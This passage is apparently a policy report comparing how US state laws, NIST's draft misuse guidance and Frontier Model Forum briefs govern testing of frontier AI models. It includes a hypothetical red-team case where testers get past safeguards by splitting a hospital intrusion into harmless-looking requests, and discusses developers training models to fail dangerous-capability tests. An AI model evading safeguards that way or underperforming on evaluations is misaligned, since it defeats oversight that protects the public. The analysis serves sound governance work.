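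- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This is a better guide to which capability to test than "cyber risk" or "societal risks". It also gives a level of harm, but not a threshold of capability. An evaluator knows that 51 deaths would count as a catastrophe, but not what score on a biology test would make 51 deaths foreseeable.

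Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, three of which directly concern evaluation. The developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The other subjects include how it secures unreleased models and how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices.

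The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the report to summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". As with the Seoul commitments, the developer may report that none were involved. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

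An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. The statute probably does require some assessment, even though the word "whether" suggests that a developer could lawfully do none. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document without any protocol for assessing risk would not fit that definition. The law leaves the amount and kind of testing to the developer.

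#### The penalty for breaking a promise

A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with its own framework, publish a compliant document, or report an incident, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law treats as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

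This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is a real change from the Seoul commitments. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. Take the model from the earlier example, which has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt. One company's framework commits it to ten attempts per task, but its staff run out of time and allow five. Its expected score is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

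Another company with an identical model commits only to "appropriate testing", allows one attempt and reports about 10%. The company that reported 41% ran the more informative test, but only that company has clearly broken its framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to commit only to "appropriate testing" in future.

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. If a change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification. The attorney general could argue that a very vague framework does not comply with the law. Whether that argument works will depend on how much detail the law requires, which is still unsettled.

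### What New York and Illinois changed

Other states have taken up California's approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. New York and Illinois have already enacted laws that differ from SB 53 in ways that affect testing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. An early Senate print of the bill required developers to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to state their own requirements specifically enough that a third party could readily check whether they had followed them, so a promise of "appropriate testing" would not have been enough.

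Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators then repealed the original text and aligned the Act with California's law rather than specifying the original obligations. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

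The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, still differs from California's law in two ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The bill also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements. In principle, the office could make developers report how many attempts they allowed and how much computing they used. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

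Illinois kept California's wording on frameworks and added an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

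The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, judges whether the developer has substantially complied, assesses its internal controls and explains any material deviation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Summaries of risk assessments must also be machine-readable, to make companies' claims easier to verify.

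An Illinois auditor would probably catch the company that promised ten attempts and ran five. The other company would be harder to judge, because "appropriate testing" gives an auditor almost nothing to measure against. The Act is clearer about who judges than about what they should judge. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but not to give an opinion on whether the developer's tests were hard enough or its thresholds sensible.

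### The five questions applied to the laws

"Blank" again means that the text gives no usable answer.

| Law | Which capability? | Elicitation effort | Threshold | Pass criterion | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks, broadly defined | "State of the art", with no harmonised standard | Blank | Blank | The provider; since August 2026 the Commission can test too |
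| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Critical harms | No minimum, but a repeatable record | "Unreasonable risk", undefined | Blank | The developer, with an annual auditor |
| California, SB 53 | Three routes to catastrophic risk | Blank | The developer sets and describes it | Blank | The developer; it describes its use of third parties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Blank, though regulators could ask for it | The developer sets it and describes it in detail | Blank | The developer; a state office can make rules |
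| Illinois, from 2028 | As in California | Blank | The developer sets and describes it | Blank | The developer; an auditor checks compliance |

The laws are more precise than the earlier commitments about which harms matter and the consequences of not complying, but not about how to judge a model from its test results.

### The case for leaving the method open

The reasons are partly political. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a duty to test. SB 53 later became law after losing its audit requirement and its detailed account of testing. There are also serious arguments for keeping methods out of statutes.

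Evaluation methods go out of date quickly. If a statute had limited cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens, the tests would have missed most of the ability that AISI found at 50 million, and legislators would have had to amend the statute to raise the limit. Standards bodies can revise a document without a vote in parliament, but they are also slow. More than three years passed between the Commission's request and the quality management standard of July 2026. If evaluation methods for frontier models had gone through the same process, evaluators would now be receiving instructions designed for the models of 2023.

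Companies can also game a fixed test. Developers benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so if a law named a particular set of biology questions, a developer could train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving its knowledge of neighbouring topics intact. The score would fall, but the model would remain almost as dangerous. This is a strong argument against writing test questions into law. It is a weaker argument against specifying the number of attempts, because knowing in advance that a model will get ten attempts doesn't help a developer make it look safer.

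The third argument is that regulators do not yet know enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, made this case at length in November 2026. It starts from Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma, in which acting early and waiting are both risky. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so on this view a law should let them design their own risk management but require them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies would then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to inform later rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly attributes California's choice to a belief that disclosure can build the "information infrastructure" for future policy.

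A comparison with food safety gives this argument some support. Pouget and colleagues note that experts can set a limit for lead in a food because they have reliable laboratory tests and long experience of the product. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the groups writing Europe's standards for high-risk AI can set similar numerical limits, because the systems are too varied and new, and expect the standards to describe processes that depend on expert judgement instead. If they are right, evaluators could still have to decide what counts as a pass after the standards are finished.

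### What openness costs

California's legislators wrote that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient. But SB 53 standardises only the topics that developers must cover. Two companies can each publish a summary of a cyber assessment and its result without giving the number of attempts. If one reports 10% and the other 41%, a reader cannot tell whether the models differ or the tests do. This weakens the argument from evidence, because legislators can learn from disclosures which methods work only if the disclosures are comparable.

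Minimal tests can also comply. A company that gives its model one attempt with a basic scaffold and reports this accurately has met its duty to describe its testing, unless its framework promised more. Competition could encourage minimal testing, because a company that tests more thoroughly will tend to find more capability, which it then has to explain to customers and regulators. Reputation gives companies a reason to do more, and several developers already publish more than the law requires, but legislators usually write binding rules for companies that would not behave well voluntarily.

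The third drawback is weak enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely. That result depends on the principles chosen, but the point about verification follows from the statute itself.

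SB 53 gives the state some ways to check on developers. Employees who work on catastrophic risk can report dangers to the attorney general with protection from retaliation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Officials therefore rely on what developers and their employees report, because the law does not entitle them to obtain a model and test it, as the Commission now can. The phrase "trust but verify" thus describes the EU's arrangement at least as well as California's.

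Ziosi and colleagues recognise some of this. They want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and they say the state has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Since working on the report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services.

As with the earlier commitments, the arguments for leaving the method open are stronger for omitting thresholds and pass criteria than for omitting any mention of elicitation effort. A duty to record the test settings would not reveal any questions in advance, and legislators could have taken the wording from SB 1047. If a company objected that publishing its most effective elicitation techniques would help attackers, it could give those details to a regulator in confidence and still publish the number of attempts and the computing budget.

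### A default method with reasons for departing from it

A middle option between fixing the method and leaving it open is to set a default that companies may depart from if they explain why. British rules on company boards have long worked this way and call it "comply or explain". An AI regulator might publish a default for cyber tests with safeguards off, ten attempts per task, and a token limit high enough for scores to stop rising. A developer could use a different method but would have to describe it and explain why they chose it.

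This deals fairly well with outdated methods, because developers with better ones can switch at once and give their reasons, which the regulator can then use to update the default. Gaming is manageable if the default sets the procedure but the questions stay secret or keep changing. The regulator does not need to know the perfect number of attempts, because even an imperfect default gives everyone a common reference point.

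Comparison is harder, because companies can depart from the default in different ways. One remedy is to require developers to report the default result alongside their own. A company might argue that a single attempt is the right test for laboratory advice, since a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one. It would then publish 10% for one attempt and 65% for ten, and explain why it relies on the lower figure. Readers could disagree with that reasoning. The extra runs would cost much less than training the model did.

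The approach also needs somebody who can reject a bad reason for departing from the default. Otherwise a developer could write "we judged one attempt sufficient", and the default would be optional. A default can also discourage developers from testing further. If meeting a default of ten attempts brings legal protection, a developer gains little from an eleventh that might reveal a problem. A regulator could reduce this risk by withholding protection from any company whose scores were still rising when its test stopped.

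The EU comes closest to this approach. The Code of Practice is the default, but providers may use other adequate means, and the Commission can judge those means and test the model itself. A separate Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026, would have used the same default. It would have treated a developer with a similar safety protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU Act.

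The state laws in force or awaiting their start dates have a weaker link to a default. They require a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The developer does not have to adopt any particular one or justify leaving it out, but a published standard would at least give an attorney general or an auditor something to compare the framework with. The value of that comparison depends on what the standards bodies, NIST and the industry have written about testing.

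## What does NIST's misuse-risk guidance tell a developer to do?

NIST's guidance on testing frontier models for misuse, AI 800-1, exists only in draft. The NIST office then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote it to carry out an instruction in Executive Order 14110. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) came out for public comment in July 2024. A revision, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025 and is the latest version. Both are voluntary and cover only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

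The 2025 draft has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of releasing the model.
5. Reduce that risk before release.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the developer manages misuse risk.

Under each objective, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of what to document. Developers may meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. A developer that prefers a different practice can document it in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well. This resembles "comply or explain", but nobody has the authority to reject a poor explanation.

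To see how much the guidance settles, suppose a developer is planning a model that it expects to be much better at writing software than its last one.

### From a threat profile to an estimate of harm

Before training starts, the developer should list threat profiles. A profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and what harm would follow. Our developer writes one about a criminal gang that extorts hospitals. The gang has to find a way into a hospital's network, move through it, copy the patient records and encrypt the originals. The developer expects the model to help most with getting in and moving around. A foreign intelligence service could use the same skills, but it has more money and different aims, so it would need its own profile.

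The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For crimes that already happen often, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting from what they cost now and asking how much the model would add. A model could let each attacker mount more attacks, make each attack more likely to succeed, or let more people attack at all. The institute gives the example of a model that automates a task taking up 20% of an attacker's time:

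1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

The attacker can now carry out 25% more attacks in the same time. If this kind of extortion costs hospitals $400 million a year (an invented figure), the model would add $100 million. A model that automated half the work would double the number of attacks and add $400 million. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be so regular. Each extra target may be harder to break into than the last, or attacks that take less work may attract new criminals.

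These estimates count only marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what attackers could already do with existing tools, including other companies' models. That is reasonable, because a developer should not be held responsible for information that any search engine provides. But the baseline rises with every release. If ten models in a row each increase the harm by 10%, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), while each developer can accurately report a modest increase. The institute recommends updating the estimates as conditions change, but it sets no limit on the total.

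The guidance also does not specify whether $100 million is too much. Under Objective 2, developers plan safeguards to match the capabilities they expect and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". The developer in our example decides it can tolerate $30 million a year in added harm. A competitor could choose $300 million and follow the guidance just as closely.

### Cheap tests first

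Objective 4 covers measurement. Practice 4.1 is to evaluate the model's capabilities during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests that may indicate the model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the evaluator moves on to more expensive and more precise tests.

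This works because failure on an easier task is stronger evidence than success. A model that cannot find a planted flaw in twenty lines of code will probably not find one in a hospital's remote-access software, but a model that finds the planted flaw might still fail at the hospital. So a simple test can show that a model probably lacks a dangerous capability, provided that the test is easier than the crime and the evaluator tried hard to get the model to perform well.

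Our developer gives its new model 50 "capture the flag" hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The new model solves 28, while the previous one, which is already on the market, solved 15. This shows that the new model is considerably better than one whose real-world misuse the developer has been able to observe, which is enough to justify a more expensive test. But the puzzles are simpler than real software and designed to be solvable, so the developer can't use the score to estimate the model's chance of breaking into a hospital's systems. The developer should also check that solutions to the puzzles were not in the training data, since a model that has seen them will score too high.

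Cheap tests clear fewer models as the models improve. The institute noted in January 2025 that leading models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than chemical or biological misuse, which limits what developers can learn from those tasks. AISI's results with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 suggest that simple cyber tests now have the same problem. For the strongest models, cheap tests mainly help developers decide where to spend money in the next stage of testing.

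### How hard to try

For the more expensive test, the developer builds a copy of a hospital network and has the model attack it without human help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators "maximize model performance" by adjusting the prompts or the scaffold, or by fine-tuning the model. The White House commitments, the executive order and the state laws contain nothing as direct about elicitation.

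The appendix on cyber misuse suggests that evaluators keep a separate set of similar tasks for development, try different scaffolds on it, read transcripts to find out why attempts failed, and then run the real test with the best scaffold. It also suggests giving the model the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, and installing any missing tool that the transcripts show the model trying to use.

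With an ordinary scaffold, the model captures the practice network in 1 of 10 runs. After two engineers spend two weeks following this advice, it succeeds in 4 of 10. The main text's instruction to "maximize" doesn't specify when to stop, and there is always another prompt to try. The appendix instead sets the goal of making the test about as effective as the attacker's own use of the model would be. A developer could cite the appendix to justify stopping after two weeks, and a critic could cite the main text to argue that the developer should have continued.

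The institute partly deals with this by recommending that evaluators allow for any gap between the resources they used and those an attacker could use. Our developer's engineers had two weeks, while the gang might have six months. The appendix suggests basing the allowance on evidence, and making it larger if the model differs so much from earlier ones that existing scaffolds may not suit it.

Suppose that the previous model's success rate on a similar test was 20% at release, and that outsiders with better scaffolds had raised it to 30% six months later. The developer could add the same 10 percentage points to the new model's 40% and get 50%. It could equally assume that the rate will again grow by half:

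0.40 × (0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.60

Both methods use the same evidence, and both comply with the guidance. Ten runs also leave the true success rate very uncertain. With 4 successes in 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The guidance does not set a minimum number of runs.

The guidance is more helpful on how to count attempts. In the appendix, NIST advises evaluators to consider whether the attacker could retry freely or would have to succeed on the first try, and what the attacker would pay. If a run costs $300 and a ransom might bring in $500,000, a ransomware gang can afford hundreds of runs, so a test that allows only one would understate the danger. The evaluator still has to choose the number of attempts, but NIST gives a reason for choosing a high or a low one.

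#### A record that someone else could repeat

The documentation for Practice 4.1 includes the tasks used for each threat profile, their results, and a description of each test "in enough detail to reproduce it". The U.S. AI Safety Institute's examples of such details include prompts, the settings used to run the model, and any AI model that did the grading. They don't include the number of attempts or the token limit, but nobody could reproduce a test without knowing both. Under Objective 7, developers should also publish their methods and results in as much detail as they can safely disclose.

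This would supply the record of elicitation effort that the five earlier texts did not expressly require. A reader could see that our developer's score rose from 10% to 40% after two weeks of work and judge whether two weeks was enough. But the guidance is voluntary, and a developer may keep the documentation internal.

### What different tasks can show

An evaluator also needs to know how much they can infer about one task from a result on another. Appendix C classifies tests by the setting in which the model works, how evaluators grade its work, whether the model acts alone or helps a person, and whether the result is meaningful by itself or only in comparison with another model or a human. In our hospital test, the model works alone in a computer environment, and a program grades it by checking whether it captured the network.

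The appendix then describes five ways in which a test can relate to the misuse it stands for:

- **Close match.** The task is essentially what a malicious user would attempt, such as an authorised break-in at a real organisation.
- **Safe proxy.** The task needs the same capabilities but is less dangerous, such as making a harmless biological agent with properties like those of a weapon.
- **Subtask.** The task is one step of the misuse, such as fixing a simple fault in a piece of malware.
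- **Similar capabilities.** Experts think the task needs related skills. If the relation is distant, the result is useful only where a large error is acceptable.
- **Simpler task.** Experts are confident that the misuse is harder, so failure is reassuring.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute regards a model's failure at a subtask as potentially strong evidence that it will do badly at the whole task. This makes sense when the model works alone, because a model that succeeds at a necessary step only 10% of the time cannot complete the whole task more often than that. But if the people in our example gang can do that step themselves and the model can do the rest, the model's failure at the step is weak evidence that the gang will fail. A developer with a profile of a human attacker therefore needs to test people and the model together, in an uplift study or some other way, as well as testing the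 model alone.

Such studies are most important in biology, where much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse recommends enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to be a concern. If a study compresses a project of several weeks into a few hours, its designers should make the task smaller or allow proportionally more time. They should test participants' skills at the start, because people misjudge their own. They should also look closely at the best performers, whose results an average can hide. Suppose that 30 novices complete an average of three steps with a model's help and two without it. The effect looks small, but two of those with the model may have finished the entire protocol, and that would be the most important result.

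Developers that cannot afford laboratory work can compare their model with one that has already been tested in the laboratory. If model A gave novices substantial help there and model B scores much lower than A on written questions about laboratory problems, the developer of B might conclude that its risk is manageable. This inference depends on the written questions predicting laboratory success equally well for both models.

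### Attacking the safeguards

After measuring what the model can do without safeguards, the developer should have a red team try to get past them (Practice 4.2). The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the team a clear goal, a measure of success, a reason to succeed, and at least as much information as an attacker would have. The developer should compare the team's skills, time and resources with the attacker's. If the team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or breaking the task into easier pieces. The developer should also consider waiving the terms of service so that testers do not risk legal trouble for doing their job.

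Our developer hires four outside specialists for three weeks. The safeguards block open requests to attack a hospital, but the team gets around them by dividing the attack into small requests that each look like routine network maintenance. The developer adds a monitor that examines a user's requests together, and no one gets past it in a second exercise.

From this the developer estimates that the safeguards would stop 95% of the misuse. The guidance gives no formula for this estimate, and four people working for three weeks cannot establish such a precise figure. The institute acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle and calls the methods for evaluating them "nascent".

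### The decision to release

Under Objective 5 the developer estimates the residual risk, which is what remains once the safeguards are in place. After the hospital test it has concluded that the model could automate about half of the gang's work, which would add $400 million a year in harm if nothing prevented it. If the safeguards stop 95%, the residual risk is:

$400 million × (1 − 0.95) = $20 million

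Under Practice 5.3, a developer that cannot adequately manage the risk should decide whether to modify or delay the release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends considering whether more safeguards are feasible, whether more time would produce a better estimate, and whether a more limited release would be wiser.

The developer should also consider a margin of safety between the risk it has estimated and the risk it expects in the real world, because attackers may learn new ways to use the model or get around its safeguards after release. The margin should be larger when the potential harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain, but the guidance does not suggest a size.

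In our example, the same evidence leads to different decisions depending on the size of the buffer. If the developer adds a quarter to its $20 million estimate, it gets $25 million, which is within its tolerance of $30 million, and it releases the model. If it doubles the estimate, it gets $40 million and has to change its plans. Doubling seems more sensible given how little the developer knows about its safeguards, and even that may be too small a buffer. If the safeguards stop 90% of misuse instead of 95%, the residual risk is $40 million before any buffer is added.

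A developer could also leave out the attacker's advantages altogether. The guidance mentions them in its advice on capability tests, its advice on red teams and its definition of the margin of safety. An evaluator might make no allowance for them in the test result, assuming the margin will cover them, while a manager sets a small margin, assuming the test result already covers them. A developer can prevent this by recording the allowance once, as a number, and showing where it enters the calculation.

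The developer doubles the estimate and decides on a staged release. For the first few months, only verified hospitals and security companies can use the model, so that they can find and fix flaws before criminals can look for them. The institute suggests this approach for models that are very capable at hacking, but warns that organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them. A hospital with ten-year-old equipment may therefore not benefit from early access.

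Finally, the developer documents why it decided that it had managed the risk adequately, including that the risk was "within the organization’s risk tolerances". This is the closest thing to a pass criterion in the guidance. The developer itself sets the tolerance and the buffer, estimates how well the safeguards work, and judges the result.

### What changed between the drafts

The 2024 draft was shorter and had none of the appendices on types of test, biology or cyber misuse. It was firmer about decisions.

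| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Define a risk threshold for each threat profile and document it | Consider the risk in the context of the organisation's tolerances |
| Elicitation | Test systems that are "reasonably optimized for performance" | "Maximize model performance" |
| Red team's task | Before judging misuse unlikely, verify that a well-resourced team cannot manage it | Evaluate whether a well-resourced team can manage it |
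| Red team's independence | Rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent | Consider independence along with expertise and other factors |
| Unmanaged risk | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| Margin of safety | Between the estimated risk and the organisation's tolerance | Between the estimated risk and the expected real-world risk |

The revision is more helpful to evaluators but puts fewer constraints on managers. The loss of the documented threshold is probably the most important change. In the 2024 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended setting a threshold for every threat profile during planning, so our developer would have had to document its $30 million threshold. Under the 2025 draft, it could choose its tolerance after seeing the $20 million estimate. That leaves more room for the unconscious bias that Bazerman and colleagues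 described in auditors.

The change is smaller than it appears, because developers chose the number under both drafts, and the 2024 draft let them keep revising their thresholds as expected benefits changed. The 2025 draft also keeps some advance commitment, since developers should still match safeguards to expected capabilities beforehand, record the criteria they used and plan for safeguards that prove inadequate. They may delay development itself if no practical safeguard is good enough.

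In the 2024 draft, a developer that wanted to call misuse unlikely had to show that a capable red team had tried and failed. This was a rough pass criterion, though the draft did not define an "adequately resourced" team. The 2025 draft keeps the exercise but does not specify what a developer should conclude from the result.

### What commenters wanted

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the 2024 draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommended expanding several of the draft's objectives and organizing all of them by stage of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the draft but wanted later guidance to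 cover accidents and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024)).

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked the institute for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to networks of AI agents, where misuse of one agent could spread to others. It also asked the institute to separate predictable risks from those that depend on how people use a model.

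Industry groups put more weight on flexibility. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 members, objected in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. Because methods for measuring misuse risk were limited, SIIA also wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" wherever it could not offer technical guidance on carrying them out.

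The 2025 draft made concessions to both sides. It includes a diagram showing where the seven objectives fall in a model's life cycle, a practice on reporting misuse incidents, and far more detail on testing. It still covers only misuse. NIST also revised the guidelines to support "proportional application" for developers of open models, which anyone can download. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

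SIIA got part of what it wanted. A footnote in the 2025 draft acknowledges that some objectives may be hard to achieve with current science, and that the practices may then only help developers move towards them. The footnote covers the whole document, so readers cannot tell which practices are ready for use. Labels on individual practices would have been more informative. Evaluators already know how to keep a reproducible record of a test, for example, but nobody can yet reliably convert the results of a red-team exercise into a figure like 95%. A company might treat an "aspirational" label as permission to skip a practice, but the institute could have reduced that risk by asking companies to report what they had tried and why it fell short.

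### A draft without a final version

Comments on the 2025 draft closed on 15 March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. No final version has appeared. In early December 2026, the only entry on AI 800-1 in NIST's list of news from the centre was still the January 2025 draft. The list could be incomplete, but NIST had twice put the document out for comment and would have had good reason to announce a final version.

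By then the institute had a different name and purpose. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre would still evaluate models under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, compare American models with those of adversaries, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The statement did not mention AI 800-1.

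CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre's tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost the same as those of June 2025.

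Since 2025 the centre has written narrower documents about running and analysing tests, including AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks and AI 800-3 on statistics. A draft on uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027. None of these documents follows up on Practice 5.3, which covers deciding whether to release a model.

NIST never finished AI 800-1, which weakens the comparison that the state laws make possible between a developer's framework and national standards. A company can follow the guidance and report that it does, but a company that ignores it can accurately tell an attorney general that it is unfinished.

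## What did developers agree on through the Frontier Model Forum?

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate industry best practices. The obvious source of such practices is the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which six leading developers fund and help write.

### Who belongs and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other signatories of the Seoul commitments, including xAI and Mistral AI, are not members. According to its *Membership* page, new members must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. They must also commit to at least three years of financial support.

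The Forum is a nonprofit in the US tax category that trade associations use. Its *Our mission* states that members' fees fund the Forum and that it does not lobby. Its operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, or about $500,000 per member. Each member has a seat on the board. Four of the six people named in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) had job titles in policy or public affairs, and none had a title in testing.

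The Forum's first brief on evaluation is based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms. For its work on biology, the Forum also brought in outside experts, who met regularly with the firms' own experts.

### The first briefs

The Forum gave its plainest advice in July 2024, in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It recommends that evaluators:

- consult experts in the subject from design to interpretation;
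- test the finished system, with its safeguards, as well as the model underneath;
- consider measuring marginal risk, such as what a model adds to a web search;
- word each task in several ways, because small changes in wording can move scores a great deal;
- test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks;
- publish some test questions and keep others secret.

The last item is a sensible compromise because outsiders can judge the quality of the published questions, while the secret ones stay out of future models' training data. But the Forum does not suggest how many wordings to try or what to do with the results. If a model scores 35% with one wording and 55% with another, it reaches a 50% threshold if the evaluator uses the higher score, but not if the evaluator uses the average of 45%.

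The Frontier Model Forum published its taxonomy of pre-deployment evaluations in December 2024. It calls tests with safeguards off "maximal capability evaluations" and tests with safeguards on "safeguard evaluations". Evaluators usually run a maximal capability evaluation after training the model to follow instructions but before adding safeguards, and they may use any tool that fits the attacker they have in mind. Developers should repeat a safeguard evaluation when they change the safeguards, train the model further or give it a new tool.

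At the end of the taxonomy, the Forum promised briefs on topics such as the "depth and frequency of testing". Its *Publications* page, which runs to 31 July 2026, lists no brief with that title. A later report covers when to test, but the Forum has not recommended how much testing to do.

On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy for biology. It divides evaluations into four domains: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to carry out research steps automatically. It also divides hazardous knowledge by stage of an attack, from the first idea to spreading the effects. Readers can use these categories to ask which biological abilities a company tested. A developer might have tested its model's textbook knowledge thoroughly without checking whether the model could help fix a failed experiment. Of the 18 public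 sources in the Forum's list, 12 used benchmarks and six used controlled studies with people. The taxonomy does not specify which domains a developer should cover before release.

### From a threat scenario to a conclusion

In April 2025, the Forum covered methods in much more detail in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The Forum describes the report as a "field-wide perspective" based mainly on members' practices, and does not attribute the methods to any one firm.

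An assessment starts with threat modelling, in which the developer and subject experts write scenarios much like NIST's threat profiles. These scenarios determine which evaluations to run. Analysts then combine the results with expert judgement to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework. There are three common kinds of assessment.

| Assessment | What evaluators do | Result that would clear a model | Time |
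|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare its benchmark scores with an earlier model's | It scores below a model judged safe without safeguards, or close to one whose safeguards it will share | Days |
| Bottleneck | Test a skill whose absence stops most attackers | It cannot supply the skill | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Threat simulation | Act out much of an attack in safe conditions | It adds little or nothing to the chance of success | No figure; "extremely resource intensive" |

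As in NIST's draft, a developer can begin with the cheapest, though in practice firms may run several at once.

#### Comparing a model with its predecessor

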